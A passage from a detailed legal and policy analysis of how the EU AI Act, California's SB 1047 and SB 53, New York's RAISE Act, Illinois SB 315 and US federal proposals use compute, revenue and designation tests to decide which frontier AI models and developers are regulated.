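The scheme looks like a workable way to count, but its legal basis is uncertain. The study does not address whether the Act allows the Commission to require such reports. Many of the reporting companies would only host other developers' models, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to a model's provider, not to hosts.

It is also unclear whether reach alone can justify a designation. Article 51(1)(b) allows designation for an equivalent "impact", and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from others with an equivalent impact. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities, and Röttger and colleagues argue that the risks of reach do not depend on such capabilities. If the Commission designated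 a popular but mediocre chatbot, the provider could argue that the model poses no systemic risk as the Act defines it. The Commission could point to recital 111, which treats reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it.

Röttger and colleagues warn that bringing models into the class because of their reach could dilute the focus on frontier risks and stretch the regulator's staff, though they do not say whether reach should count. Some of the heavier duties, such as protecting a model from theft, would also do little about bias.

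### ESM3, a protein model below the threshold

Biological models are a harder case for the power to designate. In 2024, the company EvolutionaryScale released ESM3, a family of models for designing proteins. The user supplies part of a protein's amino-acid sequence, its three-dimensional structure or its function, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters are available only through the company's API, which filters requests for safety.

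Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that the Act should cover ESM3 but in practice does not, and that designation is the easiest short-term remedy. They divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including design and weaponisation. They argue that making several steps easier raises the chance that an attacker completes them all, even if no single step becomes trivial.

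For the legal case, they rely mainly on criteria (d) and (e). Their figures also allow a rough assessment under most of the others.

| Annex XIII criterion | ESM3 | Strength of the case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 1.4 billion to 98 billion | Weak: V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion |
| (b) Data | 771 billion tokens | Weak: about 2% of V4-Pro's total |
| (c) Training compute | 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP | Weak: about a tenth of the threshold |
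| (d) Inputs and outputs | Protein sequences, structures and functions | Strong: the annex names biological sequences |
| (e) Capabilities | At the frontier of protein design | Strong in biology, absent elsewhere |
| (f) Business users | No figure given | Unknown |
| (g) End-users | No figure given | Unknown |

The compute figure needs correcting, and the correction weakens the case. Qureshi and colleagues attribute 1.07 × 10^24 operations to the smallest version, but 6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) is only about 6.5 × 10^21, less than a hundredth of that. The same calculation for the 98-billion-parameter version gives 4.5 × 10^23, and training on the data more than once could account for the difference. The published figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the largest version. If so, the version anyone can download falls well below even the 10^23 operations in the Commission's rough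 test for a general-purpose model, and EvolutionaryScale keeps the version trained with substantial compute behind a filter.

The strongest objection, though, is that ESM3 may not be a general-purpose model, in which case the Commission cannot designate it even if it meets the criteria in Annex XIII. Qureshi and colleagues have some support in the Act for treating it as one. Recital 98 says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained by self-supervision on a large amount of data, should count as general. ESM3 can also perform several distinct tasks, such as predicting a protein's structure, describing its function and generating new sequences.

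But all of these tasks concern proteins. If variety within one field were enough, a chess program that played games, annotated them and composed puzzles would arguably be general-purpose too. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that the Commission's guidelines are against them. The guidelines use the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, as a criterion, and give models of "physical systems" as an example of what falls outside the definition.

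The best answer to this is the reference to biological sequences in Annex XIII, which suggests that legislators had such models in mind. It is not conclusive, because the annex applies only to models that are already general-purpose. The reference could cover a language model that also reads and writes DNA without covering a model that handles only proteins.

The evidence of danger is also thin. Qureshi and colleagues describe their risk ratings as subjective and untested by measurement, and they reduce the difficulty of getting materials and laboratory access to a single step in their chain. They cite other researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to increase the real-world risk. EvolutionaryScale could also invoke the Act's exemption for models made solely for scientific research, though its commercial licences would undermine that argument.

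The guidelines call for case-by-case assessment and do not bind the Commission absolutely, but EU courts expect the Commission to follow its own published guidelines unless it gives good reasons not to. Qureshi and colleagues suggest designating ESM3 and preferably revising the guidelines soon afterwards, but it would be safer to revise the guidelines first.

Even a successful designation would come late. Providers of models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and already downloaded copies of the open version would stay in circulation. The paper also proposes amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model without first showing that it is general-purpose. This fits the problem better but requires new legislation.

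### Getting out of a designation

Under Article 52(5), a provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation once six months have passed since the decision. The request must contain "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but does not have to reassess the designation. If it reassesses and keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

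A new reason could be that the best models have improved and the designated model no longer compares with them, or, for a model designated because of its reach, that users have left. The six-month wait suits the second case poorly. Röttger and colleagues want the authority to check user numbers every month, but a chatbot that lost most of its users in the second month would stay designated until at least the sixth, unless the Commission acted on its own initiative.

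A provider that thinks the decision was wrong from the start has to go to court instead. The Act creates no special appeal against a designation, so the ordinary rules of EU law apply. The provider can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, normally within two months of learning of it, and either side can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. For a decision made on 1 March 2027, the time to sue would run out in May, but the provider could not request reassessment until September, so a provider that waited for reassessment would lose its chance to challenge the original decision.

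In technically complex cases, EU judges have traditionally checked whether the Commission got the facts right, followed the procedure, gave adequate reasons and avoided obvious errors. They do not usually redo the assessment. A provider would probably do better to show that the Commission misread a benchmark or ignored a criterion than to argue that it gave autonomy too much weight. The provider would have to carry out its duties in the meantime unless the court suspended the decision. A campaign group that thinks the Commission should have designated a model would struggle to bring a case, because private parties can generally challenge only decisions that affect them directly and individually.

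### Changing the test without a new law

The Commission can also change the test through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under a power in the Act. This is much quicker than amending the Act. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents member states' governments, can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if either extends the period.

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" amend the thresholds and add to the benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms have improved. It could raise the 10^25 threshold to exclude models that have fallen behind, lower it to include efficient ones, or name particular tests as evidence of high-impact capabilities. Article 52(4) empowers the Commission to specify and update the criteria in Annex XIII. It could, for example, replace the figure of 10,000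 business users or set one for end-users.

The Commission does not appear to have used either power. Its text of Article 51, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still has the original threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations, and there is no sign of a delegated act on Annex XIII. The Joint Research Centre has done some preparatory work. In October 2025 it released six studies, including the study of reach and another that proposes a way to identify high-impact capabilities.

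The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications that Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July. The Omnibus did not change Articles 51 and 52. The Commission's online version of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus changed, and these two articles have no marks.

### No public list so far

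Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of both designated models and those above the threshold, and to keep it up to date. The Commission doesn't appear to have published one yet. Its page on Article 52 has no list, its FAQ names no designated model, and its August 2026 announcement that enforcement had begun mentions neither a list nor a designation. The Commission therefore seems not to have used its power under Article 51(1)(b).

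In August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, a separate law on online services (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). That decision concerns the chatbot as a service and does not put any of the models behind it into the AI Act's class.

The Act sets no deadline for the first list. The exception for trade secrets may explain some gaps, since even the existence of a model still in training may be confidential, but it is harder to see how the name of a model already on sale could be a secret. Without a list, a company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot look up whether that model carries the heavier duties, and asking the Commission may not help. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September 2026, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, the Commission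 would not tell the German news site heise which model versions were available in the EU.

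## California: from training cost in SB 1047 to revenue in SB 53

California enacted its frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. A developer can tell whether the law covers it from the compute used to train its largest model and its revenue for the previous year, without a list or a regulator's decision. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have used training cost instead of revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, partly because of how it selected models.

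### SB 1047: compute and cost together

State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The final text, archived in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that compute cost more than $100 million. The developer would estimate the cost using average cloud computing prices at the start of training. A company that owned its chips would therefore use the rental price rather than its own costs, and it could work out before training whether the bill would cover the model.

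The price of compute determined which threshold was harder to meet, 10^26 operations or $100 million. A run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million when 10^18 operations cost $1. At 25 cents, the same run costs $25 million, and the bill would have covered only models trained with more than 4 × 10^26 operations. Because compute tends to get cheaper, the cost test would gradually have excluded models that the 10^26 threshold alone would have covered. The bill would also have raised the dollar threshold with inflation from 2026.

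SB 1047 had a separate test for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on additional data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. Below that level, the original developer generally kept some responsibility for the modified copy, which the bill called a derivative. But, probably because of a drafting mistake, the definition of a derivative included a lightly fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed by spending $50,000 on fine-tuning.

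From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated both compute thresholds every year, with the approval of a new nine-member board. Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, pointed out that the agency could not adjust the dollar threshold. The agency could have narrowed the law by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would have had little effect, because a model trained with less compute would usually cost less than $100 million. For example, training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 operations, which would cost about $10 million at $1 per 10^18 operations, so the agency could not have extended the law to a model like it.

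In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom asked whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and compute at all, or on an evaluation of its actual risks. He warned that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the ones it covered. In a passage reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the later bill, he also objected that SB 1047 was too broad because it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not the system was used in a high-risk setting.

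Newsom was right that a model's training cost is different from its risk. But a law based on actual risk needs evaluations that regulators can rely on, and the experts he appointed after the veto did not think such evaluations were ready.

### What the California Report recommended

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a working group. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), was published in June 2025 and includes a chapter on thresholds.

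They sort thresholds by what they measure:

- the developer, for example its number of employees
- the cost of building the model, which for them includes training compute as well as money
- the model itself, for example its score on a test of finding software flaws
- its impact, for example its number of commercial users

They advise lawmakers to start from the rule's purpose. A law meant to protect startups could exempt firms by headcount or revenue, while a law meant to prevent misuse could classify developers by their models' scores on tests of the dangerous ability.

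However, the measure that best fits the purpose may not work in practice. Test results and user numbers come too late for some duties, because a developer that finds out after release that it is covered cannot go back and follow rules about training data. Some measures are also hard to agree on or hard for outsiders to check. The working group cites an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that many companies may decide a rule doesn't apply to them if the decision is theirs alone.

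Because of these trade-offs, the working group argues against relying on one measure. Compute does well on timing, and data-centre operators may be able to verify it. But different kinds of model use very different amounts, any threshold becomes outdated as algorithms improve, and compute does not measure how many people will use a model or for what. Distillation and synthetic training data also make compute harder to count. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that lawmakers should not use compute alone, and that it may work best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply and identifies developers who need closer scrutiny. LawAI's *Commentary* on the draft report agreed, and called capability evaluations a particularly promising complement.

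The working group was more sceptical of tests based on a firm's general size. Such tests can miss small developers of influential models (the group cited DeepSeek), and even OpenAI and Anthropic may look small by headcount. Size tests can also catch huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The group considered evaluations of risk and measures of real-world impact promising for safety policy, but it was unclear which evaluations to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know who uses it. The group wanted lawmakers to be able to replace whichever metric they chose, as well as update the threshold.

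### How the Assembly changed SB 53

SB 53 began as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 Senator Scott Wiener expanded it to require transparency from the largest AI companies. He cited the working group's recommendations in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

At that point the bill had no revenue test. It covered anyone who had trained, or started training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027, the Attorney General could redefine the covered developers by regulation. According to an earlier committee analysis from that month, also titled *SB 53* (2025), the Attorney General could not extend the law to less well-resourced developers or to those significantly behind the frontier. If such developers seemed to create a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the Legislature a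 proposal and wait for a new law.

On 16 July the committee proposed adding a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Amendments in September raised it to $500 million and created a lighter set of duties for developers below it. They also replaced the Attorney General's power with yearly recommendations to the Legislature from the Department of Technology. According to the September analysis, the bill's supporters made these and other concessions to address opposition, including dropping independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

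The July version would have let the Attorney General change the compute figure, or perhaps replace it with a capability test, without a new bill. Removing that power made the law slower to update but had less effect on which developers it could eventually cover. Even under the July version, a small firm with a dangerous model would have stayed outside the law until the Legislature acted.

The concessions did not satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations. They argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size", and quoted the working group's warning about size tests, including its DeepSeek example. Anthropic, which supported the bill, wrote that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not face unnecessary burdens. Both sides had commercial interests in the outcome. The trade associations had a point,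 because revenue is weak evidence of what a model can do. But DeepSeek was a poor example, because its V3 and V4-Pro both used less than a tenth of 10^26 operations by the usual estimate, so they would fall outside SB 53 even without a revenue test.

### The enacted definitions and duties

SB 53 as passed, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *frontier model* as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so a very large model that only designed proteins would probably not qualify.

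A *frontier developer* is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started training one. The definition includes developers that intend to use enough compute, so a company is covered when the training run begins, before its compute passes 10^26 operations.

A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner. The Act does not limit the figure to AI revenue, so Google's advertising income counts.

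| | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new frontier model | Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | Also summaries of its risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Same |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false about catastrophic risk | Also nothing materially false about following its own safety framework |
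| Whistleblowers | No retaliation against staff who handle critical safety risks | Also an anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Safety framework | Not required | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use | Not required | Send the state summaries of assessments, normally every three months |
| Civil penalty under the Act | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

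The gap between the tiers is wider than the September analysis implies when it describes baseline requirements for every frontier developer. A smaller firm's report on a new model need not mention safety. A smaller firm that conceals a serious incident breaks the law, but the Act doesn't let the Attorney General seek a civil penalty against it. Employees can sue over retaliation at a firm of either size.

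### Which firms fall in each tier

SB 53 does not require the state to publish a list of covered firms, and most leading developers keep their training compute secret, so outsiders have to infer who is covered.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are very probably large frontier developers. Each has revenue in the billions of dollars or more, and the September analysis cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much compute as models in 2023. A hundredfold increase on GPT-4's estimated compute would give 2 × 10^27 operations, twenty times the threshold. Anthropic's letter of support also names Microsoft as a frontier lab. Microsoft easily passes the revenue test, but its status is less certain because only a company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer, and Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's models. Meta also passes the revenue test, but its Llama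 3.1 405B reached only 38% of the compute threshold, so its status depends on what it has trained since.

It is hard to name a company in the lower tier, and there may currently be none. The obvious candidates among smaller developers used too little compute. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, nearly five times as many as V4-Pro used. Arcee's Trinity used about 1% of the threshold. A company in this tier would probably be a startup spending investors' money on a huge first model before it had much to sell.

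### How well the two numbers work

SB 53 gives developers more certainty than the EU AI Act. A developer planning a training run already knows its revenue for the preceding year, and no authority can unexpectedly designate it. But the developer also cannot argue for an exemption, so a company with a mediocre model trained with more than 10^26 operations has the same duties as a company with the best model in the world. Because SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, this over-inclusion burdens developers much less than it would have under SB 1047, which required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down.

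The state is less able than the developer to tell whether the law applies. SB 53 has no equivalent of the duty to notify the European Commission, so a company that thinks it is below the threshold can stay silent. To prove that the law covers the company, the Attorney General would have to obtain its compute figure and perhaps its revenue, which private companies need not publish. Whistleblowers may help, but the Act protects only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing critical safety risks, who may not know how much compute a training run used. The working group warned about a similar situation with its New York example.

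Combining compute and revenue thresholds addresses one of the working group's objections to tests of firm size. The law does not cover a supermarket chain that experiments with small models, because the chain has plenty of revenue but no frontier model. SB 53 uses compute as the first filter, as the group recommended, but departs from its advice by using the firm's overall revenue as the second filter instead of examining the model more closely.

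The revenue test makes more sense as a measure of who can afford the heavier duties. The working group accepted revenue for that purpose, and the September analysis describes large frontier developers as "better-resourced". But revenue is a poor guide to a startup's resources. A company with $5 billion from investors and no customers can afford a safety team, but SB 53 puts it in the lower tier, while a company with $600 million in revenue and heavy losses goes in the upper tier.

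SB 53 uses revenue from the preceding calendar year, which delays when a fast-growing developer counts as large. Suppose a startup earns $200 million in 2026, releases a frontier model in February 2027, and earns $3 billion that year. It becomes a large frontier developer only on 1 January 2028. In 2027, while it is acquiring most of its customers, it does not have to publish a safety framework or summaries of its risk assessments. SB 1047 would have imposed its full duties on the startup from the outset if the model's training compute cost more than $100 million, regardless of the startup's revenue.

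But so far, the compute threshold probably excludes more capable models than the revenue test does. For example, California's law does not cover V4-Pro at all. The Legislature knew about both gaps. It found in the Act that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Newsom signed SB 53 even though the objection about dangerous small models in his SB 1047 veto message also applies to it.

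### The yearly review

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether and how to update the three definitions. The definitions should aim to cover models and developers that are actually at the frontier, and large frontier developers that are "well-resourced". The department must consider thresholds used elsewhere and comments from academics, industry, the open-source community and government. It must also favour definitions that developers can apply early and easily, and that outsiders can verify.

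These instructions support different recommendations. The September analysis says that the Department may recommend criteria based on capabilities, but the preference for early and easy tests favours keeping compute. The instruction to stay at the frontier could lead the Department to recommend a higher compute threshold as training runs grow, which would exclude more of the models just behind the leaders. The word "well-resourced" leaves more room to change the test for firms. For instance, the Department could suggest counting investment or research spending alongside revenue, which would bring in well-funded startups with no customers.

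The California Department of Technology invited comments on all three definitions until the end of May 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The state's register of agency reports, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed no filing as of August, and the Department does not appear to have published its first review by early December. The Department's recommendations will not be binding, so the Legislature would have to pass a bill to change the definitions. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, unless two-thirds of each house voted to make it effective immediately.

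*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, treats which companies to cover as one of the early decisions that will shape California's approach for years. It notes that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York, which adopted the same revenue test, and in Illinois.

Other proposals may supersede the review. In November 2026, a separate report from the Government Operations Agency recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, along with independent testing and emergency shutdown powers, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). If the standards literally covered all AI companies, they would need no frontier threshold, though the Legislature would still have to define "AI company".

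On 7 December, Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added the first revenue threshold to SB 53, introduced AB 1. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that the bill would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". The same day, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would limit the computing resources that developers can use for AI research. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that the Legislature starts work on these bills in earnest on 4 January, three days after the Department's deadline.

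## New York: a spending test replaced by a revenue test

New York now uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California, but its legislature first passed a test based on how much a developer had spent on training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on 19 December 2025, after lawmakers had agreed to rewrite it. She signed the rewritten law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

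### The spending test

The December version, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a frontier model in two ways. The first used the formula from California's vetoed SB 1047, which required more than 10^26 operations of training compute at a cost of more than $100 million. The second covered any model distilled from a larger one that met the first definition, if the compute for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

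A large developer was a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Only large developers had duties under the Act. They had to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and they could not release a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a hundred deaths from a biological weapon. A company that bought all the rights to a frontier model took over the duties that came with it.

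The $100 million total mattered only to companies whose frontier models were all distilled, because any model that met the first definition had cost more than that on its own. A company that spent $6 million distilling someone else's frontier model had a frontier model of its own but had no duties, because it would have needed 17 such models to pass $100 million and count as a large developer.

People on both sides of the debate seem to have overlooked that the distillation clause covered only developers that had also spent more than $100 million on qualifying models. BurgherGray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), a law firm's critique, warns that a startup with $30 million in capital would need full safety protocols after spending $5 million on distillation. Under the signed text it would not. Lapowsky (2025), in Transformer, a news site, reports that lawmakers included the clause to reach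 companies like DeepSeek, and quotes a source who said that dropping it "let China off the hook". But at $1 per 10^18 operations, DeepSeek would have had to train more than ten models the size of its V4-Pro to spend $100 million. The state would also have had to show that DeepSeek had distilled them from models that met the first definition, and most leading developers keep their training compute secret.

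The clause would probably have mattered most to the leading developers. A company that had trained a $200 million model would already have been a large developer, so if it then spent $8 million distilling that model, it would have needed a safety protocol for the distilled version too.

The AI Alliance's *RAISE Act campaign* argued on behalf of open-source developers that the developer of an open model would have to assess every risk from any smaller model distilled from it. The duty was narrower. The developer's tests had to consider whether others could use the model to create another *frontier* model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm, which left out distillation costing $5 million or less. Still, developers can only guess what others will make from a model that anyone can download.

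### Why the governor wanted a different test

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. In December, Hochul sent back a draft that replaced the whole text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53, according to City & State's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025). The industry group Tech:NYC supported the idea. Its president, Julie Samuels, said that if New York's framework was similar to California's, the two states would have created a national standard.

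Hochul made a similar argument when she signed the bill, saying that it created "a unified benchmark" among the leading technology states (eWEEK, *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*). In her approval message, she also complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*).

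The spending test was hard to apply precisely. The Act counted only the final training run, and the developer had to value it at average cloud prices, as under SB 1047. Cloud companies charge different prices for different chips and contract lengths, and the Act did not say which to average. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations costs $150 million at $1 per 10^18 operations but only $90 million at 60 cents, so the choice of price could decide whether the law applied. By contrast, a company already calculates its revenue for its accounts. This is the best argument for the change, though Hochul does not appear to have given it as a reason.

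Like SB 1047's cost test, the spending test would have covered fewer models as hardware got cheaper, a weakness that a reader of Mowshowitz's post on the bill pointed out.

Hochul was also under pressure from the industry. The trade groups NetChoice and the American Innovators Network had lobbied against the bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The week news of her draft came out, the political committee Leading the Future launched an advertisement attacking Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, who was running for Congress. The committee's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure* reports that Bores blamed the rewrite on pressure from Big Tech. Hochul's spokesperson told Lapowsky that campaign donations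 have no effect on government decisions.

How much the lobbying mattered is unclear. According to Lapowsky's sources, Hochul's draft went further than Tech:NYC had asked, and the group had preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to California's. This suggests she wanted to match California for its own sake.

Bores and his co-sponsor, State Senator Andrew Gounardes, had wanted California's law to be a minimum that other states could build on. In the final negotiations they kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and won a new state office to oversee the law, but they lost the spending test and the ban on releasing unsafe models. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) gives two arguments for the spending test. Many AI developers raise millions or billions of dollars from investors while earning little or nothing, and companies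 in China and elsewhere tend to have lower revenue. The argument about investors is strong, because a developer's lack of revenue doesn't make its model safer. The argument about China is weaker, because the spending test would have covered a foreign company only if it had spent more than $100 million on compute.

### The revenue test

The amendment, published as the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed the December definitions and adopted California's. Frontier models are those above 10^26 operations, and large frontier developers are those with revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

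New York removed the distillation clause without replacing it, so a distilled model is now a frontier model only if its own training used more than 10^26 operations.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as identical in scope apart from a few qualifiers. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities' academic research.

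The December version was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, but she didn't sign the amendment until 98 days after. The spending test therefore seems to have been in effect from 19 to 27 March 2026.

### Three developers under both versions

The following developers are hypothetical. The first two train their models when compute costs $1 per 10^18 operations, and the third trains later, when the price has fallen to 60 cents.

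| Developer | Model | December 2025 version | Amended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvane, a laboratory with $3 billion from investors and $40 million in revenue | 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $200 million | Large developer, with all the duties | Frontier developer, with the lighter duties |
| Brightmoor, a software company with $20 billion in revenue | Distilled from another company's frontier model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations, costing $12 million | Has a frontier model but no duties | Not covered |
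| Ostrey, a supermarket chain with $30 billion in revenue | Its first large model: 1.3 × 10^26 operations, costing $78 million | Not covered | Large frontier developer, with all the duties |

Corvane gains most from the amendment. Under the December version, it would have needed a safety protocol before releasing its model, and a first violation could have cost it up to $10 million. Under the amended law, it has only lighter duties, similar to those of California's lower tier. As in California, the Attorney General cannot seek penalties if Corvane ignores these duties. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, notes this lack of penalties in the case of false statements.

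Brightmoor has no duties under either version, although its model may be nearly as capable as the one it copied. The December version would have covered Brightmoor only after it had spent more than $100 million on such models, or nine at this price. The amended law would not cover it however many models of this size it built.

Ostrey is worse off under the amended law. The December version would not have covered its model because the training run cost less than $100 million. The amended law covers Ostrey from the day training starts, and the company's grocery sales put it in the upper tier. If compute had still cost $1 per 10^18 operations, the run would have cost $130 million and both versions would have applied.

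The amendment removes companies like Corvane from the group of large developers and adds companies like Ostrey. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* is therefore only partly right that the amendment narrows the group. Future of Privacy Forum's earlier *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) was more accurate in saying that a revenue test could bring in a "distinct group of companies".

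The change is likely to affect few real companies. Mowshowitz relays a forecast that about six American companies will be training frontier models by 2029: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and perhaps Amazon or Apple. Companies of this size would normally meet both tests. The change matters more for a laboratory like Corvane.

### Filings and the new office's powers

Unlike California, New York requires large frontier developers to identify themselves. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. If the company or its ultimate parent is privately held, it also lists everyone who owns at least 5% or did so in the past five years. A publicly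 traded company lists only owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially, and pay a share of the office's costs.

The office must publish a list of the companies that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which developers accept that the law covers them in full and ask why an obvious candidate is missing. But the list depends on each company's own view of its status, and a company that wrongly thinks its training compute was below 10^26 operations will not file. Neither will Corvane or Brightmoor, which do not have to. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of any company in the upper tier. The Attorney General can also seek up to $1 million for a first failure to submit a required document, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for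 Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The office can also make rules to implement the Act, after inviting public comment. It cannot change the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million, because both are in the statute. It could settle borderline cases, such as whether compute from an abandoned training run counts. It could also require compute figures in the disclosure statement, which would help it check the companies that file but not find the ones that don't.

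The office's power to consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" may go further, since the Act does not limit it to large frontier developers. The office could perhaps require Corvane to publish a safety framework, though the Attorney General could not fine the company for refusing. The office would have much weaker grounds for imposing anything on Brightmoor, because the Act applies only to frontier models. The legislature would have to pass a new law to cover distilled models again. The office can recommend one in its annual reports, which begin in January 2028, but unlike California's Department of Technology, it does not have to review the definitions every year.

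### Illinois SB 315

Illinois became the third state with a law of this kind when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The thresholds in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are again 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, with no distillation clause. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the definitions "materially identical" to those in California and New York. One small difference is that New York's definition of a frontier developer mentions the compute a company "intends to use" and the Illinois definition does not, so a company partway through a training run might argue that the Illinois law does not apply until it passes 10^26 operations. A larger difference is in what the law requires of large frontier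 developers. Illinois is the first state to make them hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company like Ostrey would therefore need an annual audit, while Corvane would not.

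## Proposed US federal statutes: combining compute, money and capability

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but its members, AI companies and advocacy groups have proposed them. Most proposals start from the amount of compute used to train a model, as the state laws do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a federal law should start from the company instead. Dean Ball wrote the paper before he became a White House adviser on AI, and Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

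### The case for covering companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect endless disputes over what to count. For example, a covered model might discover a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. It is not obvious whether the law should cover the new model because of its origins.

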